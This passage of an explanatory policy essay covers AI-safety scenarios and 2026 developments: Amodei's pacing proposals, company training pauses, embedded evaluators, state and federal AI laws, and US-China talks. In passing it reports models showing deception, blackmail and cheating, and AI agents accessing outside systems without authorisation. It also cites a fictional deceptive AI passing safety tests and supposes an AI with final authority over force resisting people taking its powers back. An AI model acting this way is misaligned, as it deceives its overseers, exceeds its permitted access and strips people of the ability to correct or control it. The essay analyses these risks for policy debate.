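The plan keeps AI companies privately owned. The same reader of the announcement found this implausible, because a government that feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would surely take the companies over. The Defense Production Act gives the US government some of the legal power to do so, and candidates competing to sound tough on AI might find nationalisation easier to explain than joint inspections.

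Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily break the deal, since inspectors can monitor a state laboratory as well as a private one. But it would put America's AI under one owner, weakening the protection against a president who wanted to use it to stay in power. Open research would help the public notice if he had trained the AI to be loyal to him. Kokotajlo says this isn't enough by itself, and suggests giving the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions about AI. *Additional research for Plan A* describes American governance as an especially uncertain part of the plan.

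### The handover in 2040

Alexander describes the last step as giving AI the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but aligned AI has the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. If a leader attempts a coup or orders a pointless nuclear strike, the AI refuses. The aim is to remove the dangers that come from people, including somebody breaking the deal.

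This would be a strong defence against a dictator. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a coup, and the AI has to interpret that decision in cases nobody foresaw. An AI with the final say over the use of force could also prevent people from taking its powers back. Although the plan is designed to keep everything before 2040 reversible, its last step may be permanent.

Alexander says the date is partly for the sake of the story. Once trustworthy AI holds these powers, he would let it take until 2100 to make sure superintelligence is safe. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, Kokotajlo would extend the pause before any handover. People would then have to keep the treaty in force and the secret projects small for longer than planned, without AI they could trust to help.

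## What companies and governments did in 2026 to meet the scenarios' conditions

In 2024, Amodei forecast a century of medical progress in a decade, assuming everything went right. He published essays on what that would require in January, June and September 2026, and a sequel on 30 November. Over those ten months, he went from asking for a few modest rules to asking for a law that could stop a company from training a model.

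### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about dangers. He rejects the claim that training AI to do what people ask will keep it from turning on them, because models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. He also rejects the argument that power helps with almost any goal, so training will inevitably teach a capable AI to seek it. He thinks this wrongly assumes that an AI pursues a single goal, when real models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He expects some of the resulting strange behaviour to be persistent and some to be destructive, and finds that worrying enough without a theory of how a disaster would unfold.

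At that point he wanted only limited rules, and said stricter ones would need stronger evidence of a concrete danger. Semafor lists his main remedies as controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and transparency rules.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should treat the most advanced models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

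Other proposals in the June essay are meant to prevent a few people from ruling everyone else. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and the government couldn't use them against Americans at home. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as good as the government's. That right might also slow gradual disempowerment, since citizens can't easily check officials who have much better AI than they do.

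In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay, Amodei calls for slower development. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and recent incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of misaligned agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
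2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

An Anthropic co-founder wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

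Amodei has a large commercial interest. In early June, Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing, as The Decoder reported, and its shares began trading in November. Quartz read even the January essay partly as "a positioning statement". A reputation for caution helps to attract staff and customers, and a rich company can afford strict rules more easily than a new rival can. But caution also works against his interest, because slower development costs Anthropic money. The company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against profit, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

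### Slower AI, faster medicine

Amodei wants fewer regulatory delays in medicine. He says in the June essay that regulation of AI's uses, unlike regulation of AI itself, is more likely to hold back progress than to miss a serious danger. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he expects AI to send regulators far more drugs than they can handle.

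He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of a drug's toxicity or best dose, so that companies could use the methods as soon as they worked. He also suggests synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare patients on a drug with data about similar patients instead of recruiting a placebo group. A trial like the one for rentosertib, with 320 patients, could need about 160 fewer if half would otherwise get the placebo. But the comparison may be unfair. If the data come from older records and hospital care has since improved, a useless drug will look as if it works.

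These proposals are a better answer than his 2024 essay to the objection that even excellent drugs need long trials, because they no longer rely on drugs working so well that their trials can be shorter. But they don't solve the problem of harms that take ten years to appear.

Amodei also suggests that countries agree on common standards for approving drugs, so that a drug tested in one country could reach patients in others sooner. He mentions this as one way to bring AI's benefits to developing countries.

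### Who can inspect a model

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. But the company could still use the withdrawn model outside Europe to build its next one, which is all that an intelligence explosion requires.

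American AI rules come mainly from the states. Amodei names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315, among the transparency laws Anthropic supported. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Amodei now considers transparency insufficient. If a company has to publish its test results, the public may learn that a model is dangerous, but the company can still release it.

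On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed it but thinks one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

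Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the commitment but says that neither company gives evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. This limitation is serious because evaluators would look for the causes of misalignment in a company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

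### Who can stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026). It shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company stopped its external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

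The companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them. In February Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company would therefore not pause in a close race, which is when *AI 2027*'s fictional committee has to decide whether to continue.

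During 2026, AI agents from more than one company accessed outside systems without authorisation. This weakens the assumption, made in several of the hopeful scenarios, that people control an AI until they decide to release it, although it doesn't show that the agents wanted power. Bostrom's pause before launch, for example, depends on that assumption. If an agent can escape from a test, the danger begins before release, so a power to block releases comes too late.

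In its latest delay, Anthropic has moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wants time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and over 100 more are due to follow. Smaller research projects continue.

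Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has since put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It quotes Amodei, who calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close and says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But one company's delay does little to reduce the risk from another company's model, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

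### A law that could stop training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies now need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes five rules for companies at or near the frontier. The table compares them with what Anthropic does voluntarily.

| Subject | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
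|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report before a new frontier model's training or internal use, as well as before release | Begun to assess training and internal use |
| Testing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and a power to block release, training or internal use | Tests its models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Admitted evaluators, though with less access than that |
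| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much better model can help improve the next one | Planned a trial of 14 days |
| Pace | Officials can stop training or use if safeguards fall behind capability | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each new model before that model helped to build another.

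Suppose a company needs 200 days to build its next model with its old AI, or 100 days with its newest. If it has to wait 90 days before using the newest, it does 45% of the work with the old AI and the rest in 55 days, for a total of 145 days. With a 14-day wait, the total is 107 days. The longer wait would slow the company more, but its next model would still arrive 55 days sooner than with the old AI alone.

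The rule would also rely on terms that are hard to define. A company might avoid it by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Anthropic's trial exempts safety research, but training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because nobody knows how to test reliably for future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This objection is strong if approval relies on tests of the finished model, since a deceptive AI like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*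 might pass them. It is weaker if evaluators watch the training, because they could catch a careless method even if they couldn't detect its result.

The opposite worry is that officials would get too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep others out. The first complaint is unfair to Amodei's work as a whole, because in June he wanted any blocking power restricted to the four dangers and protected from political favouritism. The second is harder to answer, because rules that apply only near the frontier spare small firms, but a firm that caught up would suddenly need lawyers, auditors and secure computers.

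Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes the essay but doubts Anthropic will fight for it. He says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. In the sequel, Amodei says federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from negligence suits. He also promises to make the five rules one of his top priorities. Anthropic's position on the next serious bill will be better evidence of its intentions than either statement.

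In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. The bill resembles Plan S, the alternative to the main plan in *AI 2040*. Under Plan S, people keep existing AI but build nothing stronger. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a federal AI law, though Trump could veto it.

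### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

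An incident channel between the US and China would be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into a power station in the other. But Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

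Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

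The promise addresses one of the worst steps in *AI 2027*, where both governments give AI control of their armies. But a person can approve a strike without deciding on it, since an officer with ten seconds to respond can do little except trust the AI's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the AI's recommendations. Liao therefore wants clear rules on which decisions people must make.

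Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details or dates, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

This falls far short of the deal in *AI 2040*, in which inspectors count chips and watch training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in America's lead. Kokotajlo expects a lead to make American leaders harder to persuade. Both could be right, because talking commits a leader to much less than accepting limits does.

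The two countries are also in dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Amodei wants both chip controls and safety cooperation, but China has little reason to see the combination as fair. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the September essay an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony".

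### Sharing the gains

Governments and companies have given less attention to who benefits from AI than to who is in danger from it. In June Amodei proposed making up the lost salary of workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, giving tax incentives to employers who avoid layoffs, and providing a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Anthropic published a policy framework on job losses at the same time and promised substantial funding for it. It has also pledged to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres.

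Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. A 2025 tax law created a small programme of this kind in the United States. It puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, whatever happens with AI. At about 3.6 million births a year, this costs $3.6 billion annually, or roughly 0.01% of the American economy. The government could expand the accounts if AI made the country much richer, but at their present size they couldn't replace anyone's wages.

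Poor countries have even less to rely on. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would share chips and medical advances with countries that meet its standards, but Trump said in November that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, other countries could still buy AI services from America, but they would lose the construction work, the taxes and any control gained from hosting the machines. In *AI 2040*, foreign governments receive data centres in return for obeying the rules, so a ban would also remove one of the few things America could offer them.

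### The case against slowing down

Trump's main argument is that America would lose the race. He rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The day after the Washington summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He sounded less certain in November, when he said the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super".

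Amodei replies that America can slow down safely if it also slows China by blocking its access to chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power, and by preventing the theft of models. Anthropic makes a similar case with two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls give democracies a commanding lead, which would leave more time for caution, and in the other, China stays close behind.

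The size of that lead is a problem for Amodei's argument. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that an extra "year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. If every American company waited six weeks and China didn't, the lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. A delay of a year or more would eliminate it. He therefore needs either export controls that work much better than today's or an agreement with China to get the time he wants. The blogger thezvi thinks the real lead is larger, because following the leader is easier than pushing the frontier forward alone.

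Mark Zuckerberg doubts that the whole industry has to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Each company knows its own model best, which is an advantage of individual delays, but they work only if every company is careful, and the careful ones lose customers to the rest. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounds more alarmed than Zuckerberg. In an essay on 22 November, he said that he could hardly imagine people staying in control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI.

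Bostrom's calculation shows that slowing down could also lead to more deaths. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He answers that progress would still seem fast and that companies would keep training models. His figures suggest that faster drug approval would be a better answer. If a drug spends seven or eight years with regulators, a reform that saved even one of those years would save patients far more time than they would lose to a six-week delay in training. A government could do both, though it would have to make sure that the faster process still caught dangerous drugs.

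How companies slow down also matters. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This would make hacking tools harder to get, but it could also delay medical research outside the AI companies while those companies kept using their newest models to help build the next ones.
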